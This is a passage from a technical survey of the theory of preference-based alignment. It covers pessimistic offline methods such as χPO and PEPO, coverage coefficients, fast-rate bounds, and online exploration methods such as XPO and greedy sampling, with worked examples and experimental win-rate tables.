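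HyPO gains no information about what people prefer, so it has no way to distinguish good unseen responses from bad ones, and its penalty holds back both. If λ is large, this includes the useful extrapolation in the linear example. In Song and colleagues' language-model experiments, HyPO outperformed DPO on summarisation but remained below PPO's published win rate. They take this gap as a hint that their theory leaves out part of RLHF's advantage, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than an implicit one.

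## Proofs of what a fixed dataset can guarantee when it covers only good responses

The KL penalty for making a response ten times more probable is the same whether the response's learned reward is based on thousands of comparisons or none. Pessimism accounts for this difference in evidence by scoring uncertain responses lower. In theory, this reduces the requirement on a fixed dataset to single-policy coverage, so the trained policy will be nearly as good as any policy that the dataset covers well. But it has been difficult to find a form of pessimism that a developer can apply to a language model.

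### Why maximising picks out the errors

Suppose a prompt has 101 possible responses, and the dataset contains pass/fail marks, which are simpler to work with than comparisons. One standard response passes 80% of the time and appears 900 times. The other 100 responses are unusual, and each passes 50% of the time and appears once.

The estimated pass rate of the standard response will be close to 0.8. Each unusual response has an estimate of either 0 or 1, and about 50 of them will have an estimate of 1. A greedy learner, which picks the highest estimate, will choose one of these and get a true pass rate of 0.5. Taking the maximum introduces a bias even though each estimate is unbiased, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. More data on the standard response would not help.

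A pessimistic learner scores each response by its estimated pass rate minus a margin. If a response appears N times, a margin of about 2/√N is enough to give a 95% probability that none of the 101 scores exceeds its response's true pass rate. The standard response then scores about 0.73 and the best unusual responses score about −1, so the learner correctly chooses the standard response.

The general argument uses the lemma from the first section, which bounds the performance loss by E_π\*[r\* − r̂] − E_π̂[r\* − r̂]. If the learned reward r̂ never exceeds the true reward r\*, the second expectation cannot be negative, and dropping it gives

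J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π\*[r\* − r̂].

The trained policy π̂ no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the data only needs to be informative about the target's responses. In the example, the estimate for the standard response before the subtraction is within 0.07 of the true value, so the loss is at most 0.14.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) states the corresponding coverage coefficients for policies that always give one response to each prompt. The policy-specific coefficient is the average of 1/π_ref for the policy's response. If the sampling probabilities match the frequencies in the example, this coefficient is 1.1 for the standard response and 1,000 for each unusual one. The all-policy coefficient takes the worst case over a set of responses that depends on the candidate reward functions. The paper's bound for a greedy policy uses the all-policy coefficient, and its bound for a pessimistic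 policy uses the target policy's own coefficient.

The target can be any policy, including the reference, which has a coefficient of 1 when it generated the data. A pessimistic method is therefore never much worse than the model it started from. But it cannot find good responses that the data barely contains. Even if one of the unusual responses had a true pass rate of 100%, the learner would have rejected it.

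### Pessimistic reward models

A learner that uses comparisons has to be pessimistic about differences in reward, such as the gap between a response and the average response in the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied this in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They proved that fitting the weights by maximum likelihood and then choosing the highest-scoring responses can fail, while a pessimistic version achieves a nearly optimal rate.

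In linear problems of this kind, the margin depends on which features differ between a response and the baseline, and by how much. If 100 comparisons vary one feature by one unit and a single comparison varies another by the same amount, the uncertainty about the second feature's weight is ten times as large, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. A response that scores high because of the second feature therefore has more subtracted from its score. The data then need to cover the features of one target policy.

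*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2023) extended the approach to general classes of reward functions. Its algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one, and evaluates each policy using the function in that set that is least favourable to it.

Neither method transfers easily to language models. The linear margin requires fixed features, and searching for the worst plausible reward function for every candidate policy is impractical when the reward function and policy are both large neural networks. Huang and colleagues conclude in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that such algorithms either restrict the policy class heavily or lose their guarantees in any feasible implementation.

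### DPO with a supervised loss

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu et al., 2024) proposes a much simpler method, which adds a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO. The extra term rewards the model for keeping a high probability on responses from a baseline policy. Developers often use the winning responses in the dataset as these baseline responses.

The link to pessimism comes from a game between the policy π, which tries to maximise the following quantity, and an adversary that chooses the reward function r to minimise it:

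E_π[r] − E_π_ref[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + L(r)/α.

Here L(r) is the loss on the comparisons. The adversary looks for a reward function r that fits the comparisons but makes the policy look poor relative to the baseline, which in this version is the reference policy. The positive number α sets how far the adversary may depart from the comparisons.

For any fixed r, the policy's best reply is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Writing r in terms of that policy, as DPO does, makes the normalising sum Z(x) cancel. What remains for the adversary to minimise, after multiplying by α and dropping a constant, is

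DPO loss − αβ E_π_ref[log π(y|x)].

The second term is the supervised loss, so training one model on the combined loss solves the whole game.

However, pessimism requires choosing the policy first and then the worst plausible reward for that policy, while the derivation chooses the reward first and then the policy. The two orders give the same answer only under a convexity condition, which roughly means that a blend of two candidate reward functions must also be a candidate. Huang and colleagues say that language models do not satisfy this condition, and prove that without it the method can lack a single-policy guarantee.

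### Penalising density ratios with χ²

Huang and colleagues keep the DPO procedure and change the penalty. Their method, χ² preference optimisation (χPO), adds a χ² divergence to the KL divergence. Up to constants, the χ² divergence from the reference is the trained policy's average density ratio,

C^π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

If the reference policy generated the data, this is also a coverage coefficient for π. It averages the ratio over π's responses, so it never exceeds the maximum ratio used in the first section.

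By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, if a learned reward has mean squared error ε on the data, its average error on π's responses is at most √(C^π ε). For any positive β, this in turn is at most

βC^π + ε/(4β).

For any policy, subtracting βC^π from its estimated reward therefore gives a score that exceeds its true value by at most ε/(4β). This penalty makes the estimate pessimistic without a separate model of uncertainty.

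A KL penalty cannot do this because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. If a response is 1,000 times more probable under the trained policy than under the reference, it adds about 7β to the KL penalty each time the policy produces it, but 1,000β to the χ² penalty. In the first section's example, the policy stays within 2 nats of the reference but overproduces one rare response so much that its C^π is nearly 50 million.

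To implement the combined penalty, χPO replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with the link function

φ(z) = z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

The implicit reward becomes βφ(z), and the method clips the difference between the two implicit rewards in each pair. The logarithm is needed because a pure χ² penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula relating the policy to its reward breaks down. The guarantee is the same if the logarithm is multiplied by any constant in (0, 1].

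If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the combined penalty keeps the best policy's density ratios at most on the order of 1 + R_max/β, whereas the limit under the KL penalty alone is exponential in 1/β. With R_max at 1 and β at 0.05, the combined penalty lowers the limit from about 500 million to about 21.

Huang and colleagues' main theorem says that for n comparisons and any target policy π\*, a suitable β gives

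J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≲ V e^(2R_max) √(C^π\* log(|Π|/δ)/n).

In this theorem, J is expected reward without a KL term, V bounds the implicit reward gaps, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and the bound fails with probability at most δ. The policy class must contain the best policy under the combined penalty. The ideal β depends on C^π\*, which nobody can compute from the data. Choosing β without it still gives a bound, but one that grows in proportion to C^π\* rather than its square root. The exponential factor arises because a comparison provides little information when one response almost always wins, and it also appears in earlier analyses based on the Bradley-Terry model.

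### A bandit with two indistinguishable rewards

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four responses. The learner is given that one of the two rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, but not which. If we take 1,000 comparisons and set β to 1/√1000, or about 0.032, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The learner then has to guess which one has the higher reward, and in this example it guesses wrong.

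| Response | Reference | True reward | Learned reward | Trained share, KL | Trained share, χ² and KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01% | 99.2% |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 99.99% | 0.8% |
| Common and bad | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Both policies use the same incorrect reward. The average true reward is 0.00007 under the KL penalty and 0.496 under the combined penalty. The KL policy also lowers the probability of both responses that occur in the data, which researchers have also observed with DPO.

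Adding a supervised loss does not help, because the two candidate policies have equal supervised losses. Swapping the two rare responses turns one policy into the other, and the reference gives both responses the same probability.

DPO would succeed in this problem with a larger β. With β at 0.145, the KL policy gives the safe response 94% of the time and earns an average of 0.47. The four-response example therefore doesn't show that every β fails. Huang and colleagues support that claim with a more elaborate construction, in which any β large enough to prevent over-optimisation also keeps the policy too close to the reference.

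They then compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, using a one-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
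| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference is within the margin of error at the usual DPO setting (first row). χPO degrades much less than DPO with long training and a small β, though its win rate also falls after four passes with β at 0.05. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at equal β, since χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's.

The single-policy guarantee also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Without it, preferences can form cycles, and a natural target is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data covers such a policy with a coefficient of at most 2, yet no algorithm can do well on both, however large the dataset. To establish that a policy is unbeaten, the data must include comparisons between its responses and those of competing policies, including responses it would never produce.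 The Bradley-Terry model removes this need by placing all responses on one reward scale.

### When the source of the responses is unknown

χPO uses the ratio π/π_ref to measure uncertainty, which is appropriate only if the reference policy generated the data. The guarantee of Liu and colleagues needs a baseline policy that the data covers well. Public datasets often break the first assumption and make the second hard to check. The responses in UltraFeedback, for example, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers can't compute. Even in the TL;DR experiment, the dataset is older than the reference model, so the theorem's assumption did not hold.

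Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Their method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO), estimates uncertainty from disagreement between several models:

1. Split the comparisons into L equal parts with no overlap.
2. Train a separate policy on each part with a DPO loss, slightly modified so that a given record of wins implies a smaller reward gap.
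3. Give each response the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, after putting their implicit rewards on a common scale.
4. Rescale these minimums so that they sum to one.

If the dataset contains many comparisons involving a response, the L policies' estimates for it will mostly agree, and taking the minimum changes little. With few comparisons, the estimates vary and the minimum is low. PEPO therefore measures uncertainty using the comparisons and does not require information about which model wrote the responses.

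The proof requires enough policies that at least one underestimates each response's chance of winning. For any given pair of responses, the chance that no policy does so is at most e^(−2L/7), where L is the number of policies. With one prompt and three responses, the theorem requires 19 policies for 95% confidence. Using more policies than necessary is harmful because each one then trains on less data.

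With N comparisons, |X| prompts and |A| responses, the resulting bound on the performance loss is, up to logarithmic factors,

√(C\* e^(R_max) |X| |A|² / N),

where C\* is the target's average density ratio relative to the true data distribution. Unlike χPO's best bound, it does not require knowledge of C\*. But this is a tabular guarantee, which treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a table. The number of possible 100-token responses is so large that the bound has no numerical meaning for a language model. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can have a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the data distribution is unknown.

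They tested the role of that distribution in a problem with three responses, where the second is best:

| Response | Mean reward | Share of data | Reference, matched | Reference, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4% | 4% | 0.025% |
| Second | 1.5 | 93% | 93% | 0.025% |
| Third | 1 | 3% | 3% | 99.95% |

With the matched reference, both PEPO and χPO outperformed DPO, which sometimes overrated one of the poorly covered responses. With the mismatched reference and β at 0.001, DPO still had that problem and χPO also failed, but PEPO found the best response once the dataset was large enough.

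χPO's failure here does not come from estimation error. Even with exact mean rewards, its formula would give the best response only about 12% of the time, because the χ² penalty treats a response that is rare under the reference as uncertain. The data contains that response more than any other. A KL penalty of the same strength would have allowed almost 100%.

For language models, Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge the results against each starting model. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply. PEPO's rose and levelled off, with three policies for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. At each method's best checkpoint, the win rates were:

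| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

They also trained the 34-billion-parameter Yi-34B and describe PEPO's performance there as convincing.

These gains are only loosely connected to the theorem. With three policies, the theoretical upper bound on the chance of failure for a single pair is 42%, which is far from a guarantee. The experiments also take the minimum at each token instead of over whole responses. On one GPU, the evaluation took about 80 hours with exact sampling from the response-level policy and about 1.25 hours with the token-level version. The paper tries several ensemble sizes but describes only one setting for each competing method, and all runs use one random seed. PEPO's output is a rule for combining several models, so it can't serve as the starting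 checkpoint for another stage of training.

### The curvature of the loss

These guarantees rely on accurate estimates of reward gaps, but training only minimises a loss. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) studies how minimising the loss leads to accurate estimates. If the loss has curvature of at least c around its minimum, a policy whose average loss is within ε of that minimum has a mean squared error of at most 2ε/c in its predicted gaps. The bound for the target policy multiplies this error by a coverage coefficient, so poor coverage does more harm when curvature is low.

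IPO's squared loss has a constant curvature of 2. DPO's logistic loss has curvature σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), where z is the implicit reward gap. This is 0.25 when the gap is zero and about 0.0007 when it is 7.3. An excess loss of 0.001 therefore limits DPO's typical gap error to 0.09 at a gap of zero, but only to about 1.7 at a gap of 7.3. Once DPO has separated the winner from the loser by a wide margin, large further changes to the policy barely affect the loss.

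Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model on TL;DR with both the logistic loss (DPO) and the squared loss (IPO). DPO peaked in quality after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO improved at a similar rate and remained stable. At the end of training, they measured a curvature of 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for IPO. Both methods used the same comparisons, so the quality of the dataset alone can't explain the difference. The theorem concerns curvature around the target policy, but they measured it at the policy that training reached, so low curvature could be a result of the collapse as well as a cause.

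Their theorem requires coverage only of the target, yet it involves no pessimism, because it assumes a limit on how negative any policy's log probabilities can be. Every policy, including the target, then gives every response at least some minimum probability, so a dataset that covers the target also covers everything else to some degree. This introduces a factor exponential in the limit. The 100-token response in the first section already has a log probability of −69, so the factor is enormous for realistic text.

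### When error falls as 1/n

Most of the bounds so far shrink as 1/√n, which means that halving the error takes four times as much data. For the KL-penalised objective, a faster rate is possible. The first section showed that a policy's shortfall on this objective is exactly β KL(π̂ ‖ π\*). A standard inequality, which Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) use in *Beyond Pessimism*, implies that if the learned reward is never wrong by more than e, the shortfall of the resulting policy is at most

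e²/(2β).

The estimation error e usually shrinks as 1/√n, so its square shrinks as 1/n. With an error of 0.1 and β at 1, the new bound on the shortfall is 0.005, compared with 0.2 from the ordinary argument. With β at 0.01, the new bound is 0.5, so the ordinary one is tighter. The fast rate therefore applies only once the reward error is small compared with β.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) locate the transition in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. Their setting is tabular, with S prompts and A responses, and the learner observes noisy rewards between 0 and 1 instead of comparisons. The algorithm averages the observed rewards for each response, subtracts a margin proportional to 1/√N, and applies the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. If C is the largest density ratio of the best policy to the reference, the shortfall is, up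 to logarithmic factors,

- SAC/(βn) when β is above √(SAC/n), and
- √(SAC/n) when β is below it.

For one prompt, 100 responses, C = 10 and β = 0.1, the bound switches to the faster rate at about 100,000 samples, ignoring constants. The bound is 0.32 at 10,000 samples and 0.01 at a million, where the slower rate would give 0.03.

A fast rate for the penalised objective doesn't imply a fast rate for plain reward, because a developer who wants to compete with the best covered policy on plain reward has to reduce β as the dataset grows, which brings back the slower rate. Huang and colleagues' guarantee for χPO applies to plain reward and has the 1/√n form.

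Ji and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match both rates up to logarithmic factors, so no offline algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The dependence on C can be seen with two reward functions that differ by Δ on a single response. If the reference produces that response with probability 1/C, a dataset of n samples contains it about n/C times, which is too few to detect Δ if it is smaller than about √(C/n). Any learner will therefore be wrong by about this much under one of the two functions. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for preference data that also depends on coverage.

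The additional factor of A required a different construction. Even as β approaches zero, the best KL-penalised policy spreads its probability over all tied best responses in proportion to the reference. If a third of the responses are tied for best and the reference is uniform, C is only 3, but the learner has to tell good responses from bad ones when each appears about n/A times.

Ji and colleagues describe single-policy coverage as both necessary and sufficient for the fast rate, citing an earlier analysis of the same algorithm. The necessity applies to the worst case over all problems with a given C. A particular problem can be much easier, for example if the rare response shares features with common ones.

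For the forward KL, *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that single-policy coverage is again enough for a 1/n rate, with an upper bound that grows as C². The paper's lower bound for the same regime doesn't include C, so it is unclear how much coverage the forward KL requires.

Learners can also reach the 1/n rate without pessimism. Ji and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Wu and others for preference data in which the learner uses its estimated reward directly, but the bound contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. For games in which two policies compete under a general preference function, Zhang and colleagues prove a 1/n rate with neither pessimism nor an exponential factor. They assume unilateral coverage, meaning the data covers every pair of policies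 in which one side plays its equilibrium strategy and the other plays any strategy. Earlier work had shown that offline learning in such games is impossible without unilateral coverage.

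## Proofs about choosing which responses to compare during training

A pessimistic learner avoids responses that its dataset barely contains, even if one of them is excellent. A developer who can collect new preference labels during training can instead have the model produce such responses and find out how good they are. This works only if the annotator sees the right responses, so much of the theory of online preference learning is about how to choose them.

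The simplest choice is to sample both responses from the current model, as on-policy DPO does. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration and proves that it can fail if the reference policy rarely produces the best response.

### Waiting for a rare response

The example has one prompt and two responses. The better response has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 1/2. The reference policy produces the better one with probability p. The learner only has to choose between two policies, the reference and the best policy π\*. In each round it samples two responses from its current policy, receives a preference label, and refits by minimising the DPO loss on all comparisons so far.

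Training starts at the reference, so if its probability p of producing the better response is small, nearly every pair contains the ordinary response twice. The implicit reward gap in such a pair is zero, so the DPO loss is log 2 under every policy. The data therefore cannot separate the two candidates, and the learner may stay at the reference. The better response appears about once in every 1/p samples, or 1/(2p) pairs, and there is a 37% chance that it does not appear in that many pairs.

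One might expect the KL penalty to make such a rare response irrelevant. But always giving a response with reference probability p costs only β log(1/p). The reward gain here is 1/2, so π\* favours the rare response whenever p is above about e^(−1/(2β)), which is 2 × 10^(−22) when β is 0.01. Xie and colleagues use p = e^(−1/(8β)). The penalty is then 1/8 at every β, while the wait grows exponentially as β falls:

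| β | Reference probability of the better response | Average wait, in labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 260 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

Until the better response appears, the learner falls short of π\* by about 0.37 on the training objective in the lower three rows.

Once the rare response has appeared, online labels greatly reduce the number of pairs needed to learn about it. With β at 0.01, a developer who samples only from the reference needs about 13 million pairs to get 100 comparisons between the two responses. An online learner that sees the rare response win once switches to π\* immediately. If it also draws one response in each pair from the reference, nearly every pair after that compares the two. But passive sampling does not make the rare response appear any sooner the first time. Xie and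 colleagues point out that RLHF with PPO fails here for the same reason, even though it samples from the current policy.

### Coverability

The example is hard only because of how the learner collects data. If it had tried its other candidate policy for a single round, it would have seen the better response. Xie and colleagues capture this with coverability, which asks for the best coverage that any distribution could provide:

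C_cov = the minimum over distributions μ of the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), over all responses and all policies in the class.

Coverability is a weaker condition than global coverage because global coverage fixes μ as the distribution that produced the data. For a single prompt, the best μ gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy in the class gives it, and C_cov is the sum of those highest probabilities. In the two-response example, π\* almost always gives one response and the reference almost always gives the other, so C_cov is about 2. The global coefficient with the reference as μ is 268,000 when β is 0.01.

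The learner does not need to find the best μ. In the proof, a response counts as new until the probabilities given to it by the policies tried so far add up to C_cov times its probability under μ. The proof shows that the probabilities successive policies place on new responses add up to at most 2C_cov over all of training. If C_cov is small, a learner that keeps trying plausible policies will soon run out of new responses.

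Coverability depends heavily on the policy class. If the class contains a separate policy for every possible response, C_cov equals the number of responses, and exploration means trying them all. C_cov can be much smaller if the policies are similar to each other or spread their probability widely. Nobody can compute it for the policies a language model can represent. For rewards that are linear in d features, it can be replaced by a related measure that grows only with d.

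### Optimism in the DPO loss

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, gets the learner to try plausible policies by adding one term to the DPO loss. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample one response to a prompt from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy.
2. Obtain a preference label and add the pair to the dataset.
3. Choose the policy that minimises the DPO loss on all comparisons so far plus α Σ log π(ỹ|x), where the sum runs over the reference responses from every round.

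The number α sets the strength of the new term, which favours policies that give the reference's responses less probability. A policy's implicit reward equals the reward it encodes minus β log Z(x), where β log Z(x) is the highest value of the training objective that this reward allows. The new term is a form of optimism because, if two policies encode the same reward for ỹ, the one with the lower log π(ỹ|x) has the higher β log Z(x), which implies that better responses exist elsewhere. The method of Liu and colleagues in the previous section adds the same quantity with the opposite sign, as a supervised loss, which makes it pessimistic.

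In the two-response example with β = 0.01, the log probability of the ordinary response is almost 0 under the reference and −37.5 under π\*. After one uninformative pair, the reference and π\* have the same DPO loss, so the extra term leads to π\* being selected, and the next pair compares the two responses.

Optimism also wastes some rounds if the rare response is bad. Suppose its reward is 0, and the class also contains a policy that ranks it correctly. Each comparison between the two responses then raises the optimistic policy's DPO loss by about 0.12 relative to the correct policy's, while the extra term lowers the optimistic policy's total loss by 37.5α in every round. The two effects balance when the learner uses a fraction 306α of its rounds on the bad response, or about 3% if α is 0.0001. The theorem's α shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so this fraction falls as training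 gets longer.

Drawing ỹ from the reference also matters, because if both responses came from the optimistic policy, both would be the rare response and the label would again carry no information. Xie and colleagues say that sampling both from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration at small β, even if the reference has good coverage.

XPO's guarantee requires the class to contain π\* and requires β|log(π/π_ref)| to be at most some V for every policy and response. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then with high probability and up to logarithmic factors in T,

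J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≲ (V + R_max) e^(2R_max) √(C_cov log|Π| / T).

This bound does not grow exponentially in 1/β, so it improves on passive sampling when β is small and C_cov is moderate. But it assumes the learner can minimise the new loss. The extra term makes the problem non-convex even for policies that are log-linear in known features, and Xie and colleagues expect it to get harder as β approaches zero. The problem becomes convex when β is at least about R_max, which is when exploration is least necessary.

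With a neural network, a developer can run gradient descent on the loss. Xie and colleagues did this for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model in three rounds, using a preference model to label the responses. After the last round, XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without optimism. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move these scores by 3 to 4 points, so the differences could be noise. The experiment departed from the theorem by sampling both responses from the current policy, and α was zero in the last round.

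### Other ways to be optimistic

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that draws one response from the policy that looks best so far. To explore, it draws the other from a policy chosen to make the comparison as uncertain as possible.

For rewards that are linear in known features, this uncertainty is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where v is the difference between the two responses' features and Σ is the identity matrix plus the sum of vvᵀ over past comparisons. Pessimistic methods for linear rewards subtract a margin based on this kind of uncertainty, whereas the second sampler favors pairs with high uncertainty, whose responses differ in features that varied little in past comparisons.

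Finding the most uncertain response exactly would require searching all possible text, so a common substitute is to sample several responses from the current policy and choose among them with a reward or preference model. A baseline model used by Xie and colleagues was trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, and scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. Sampling eight responses instead of two shortens the wait for a rare response by at most a factor of four, which makes little difference if the wait is exponential in 1/β.

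*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applies optimism to the reward estimate. Let L(r) be the loss of a reward function r on the comparisons, and V(r) the highest value of the KL-penalised objective if r were the true reward. The online method minimises L(r) − αV(r), so among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, it selects the one with the highest V(r). Reversing the sign of the αV(r) term gives a pessimistic method for offline data. Comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the reward, so V(r) is meaningful only after the method fixes a baseline.

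The method also reduces to training a policy directly, as DPO does, so a developer can run it on a language model. But its online guarantee covers only linear rewards. Xie and colleagues also note that the guarantee depends exponentially on the regularisation strength, a dependence that XPO avoids.

### Fewer labels, but not fewer samples

Labels are often more expensive than samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the two separately, for policies that are log-linear in d features. They write C\* for the largest ratio of π\* to the reference policy, which is the single-policy coverage coefficient. Active exploration can make the number of labels independent of C\*. The number of samples cannot be, because any algorithm that labels fewer than an eighth of all possible responses must, in the worst case, draw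 at least on the order of

min{ e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C\* }

samples, for rewards with a range of 1. With β at 0.05 and 8,000 features, both exponential terms are about 22,000.

The proof uses a problem with a single good response, which the algorithm has to find. A policy in the class is unlikely to produce that response unless its parameters point close to the right direction. The algorithm can either search through the directions, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d, or draw about C\* responses from the reference policy. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any policy in the class, but it assumes that the algorithm learns a response's features only by sampling that response.

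Foster and colleagues then give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and a number of samples polynomial in C\*:

1. For each prompt, draw many pairs of responses from the reference policy, and request labels only for a pair whose feature difference is unlike those of the pairs with labels so far.
2. Fit a linear reward to the labelled pairs.
3. For a new prompt, draw one response from the reference and the other from the policy that the fitted reward implies, counting a reward difference as zero if the pairs from step 1 leave it too uncertain. Label this pair, refit, and repeat.

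The labels here are numerical rewards, though the method extends to preferences. Up to logarithmic factors, the method needs about R_max² d²/(βε) labels to reach an error ε below β, whatever the value of C\*. In a problem like the two-response example, it would still draw about 268,000 responses from the reference before the rare one appeared, but it would not request labels for the repeats.

The final policy is slow to use because each answer takes on the order of C\* draws from the reference, most of which the sampler rejects. Exploring one token at a time can reduce the number of draws. If π\* never makes any single token more than twice as probable as the reference does, C\* for a 100-token response can still be as high as 2^100, even though the token-level coefficient is at most 2. Foster and colleagues prove that a token-level version is efficient if π\* is log-linear at every token,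 a stronger assumption that linear rewards for whole responses do not guarantee. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

They also argued that no change to the training loss could achieve the same thing. They proved that, if the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm that draws every labelled response from a policy in the class, as XPO does, can be efficient in both labels and running time. Under this hypothesis, even randomised algorithms need exponential time to solve the logic problem 3-SAT. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a deterministic algorithm that refutes both the standard and randomised versions of the hypothesis. The theorem is still a valid implication, but its premise is false, so it is no longer evidence that XPO's loss is intractable.

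The refutation does not provide a fast way to minimise that loss either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that a similar algorithm from OpenAI is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The refutation does not affect the lower bound on the number of samples drawn, because that bound does not use the hypothesis.

### When greedy sampling is enough

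Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their learner fits a reward to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, then computes the policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective for that reward, with no bonus for uncertainty. One response in each pair comes from this policy and the other from the reference policy. They prove that the regret, the sum of the shortfalls over all rounds, grows only as log T.

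Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a shorter argument and a cleaner bound. It is easiest to follow when the learner observes rewards between 0 and 1, and the Bradley-Terry version has the same form:

1. The shortfall in round t is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of the fitted reward, averaged over the responses of a policy that lies between the current one and π\*.
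2. The exact solution keeps every policy within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference, so any two policies differ by at most e^(2/β) on any response. The error in step 1 is therefore at most e^(2/β) times the error on the responses from any earlier round.
3. Regression limits the total of these errors over all earlier rounds to a logarithmic term. Dividing by the number of earlier rounds gives an error of about e^(2/β)/t, and the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T.

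The regret is then at most on the order of

(e^(2/β)/β) · log T · log(N T/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The bound of Wu and colleagues has the eluder dimension in place of log T. This is a measure of how often a new response can have a reward that earlier observations left uncertain, and it can be very large for flexible reward models.

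The greedy guarantee is consistent with the lower bound of Xie and colleagues because its logarithm describes only how regret grows with T, and the constant can be enormous. In the two-response example with β at 0.01, waiting 134,000 rounds for the better response to appear, at a regret of 0.375 per round, adds about 50,000 to the total. That amount stops growing once the better response appears, so it fits inside the constant, and e^(2/β) is about 10^87 at this β.

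With β at 1, the constant is only 7.4. Greedy sampling works because the limit in step 2 keeps a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference below three in a million under π\*, so never discovering it makes almost no difference. Greedy sampling is thus efficient when the penalty keeps π\* close to the reference, in which case the reference already covers π\* well.

Wang and colleagues compare their bound for greedy sampling with one for an optimistic algorithm, which has the eluder dimension in place of e^(2/β) log T. Ignoring constants, after 10,000 rounds the greedy bound is better if the eluder dimension is above about 70 when β is 1, or above 4 billion when β is 0.1. They also simulated both algorithms for 5,000 rounds on a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when β was large or moderate,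 but the optimistic algorithm did better when β was very small. Wu and colleagues had tested only β = 1, with six responses, and found similar performance, with slightly higher regret for greedy sampling.

A stronger-sounding result appears in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), which proves that the regret of greedy online RLHF stays below a fixed number however long training continues. Its conditions keep the rewards bounded and any positive regret above a fixed minimum. The fixed number is the largest possible regret in one round multiplied by

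1 + ⌈log(2N)/c⌉ + 1/(e^c − 1),

where N is a count that depends on the problem and c is an exponential rate. If c is one in a million, the last term alone is about a million rounds. This result, too, leaves room for a long wait at the start.

### Comparisons that saturate

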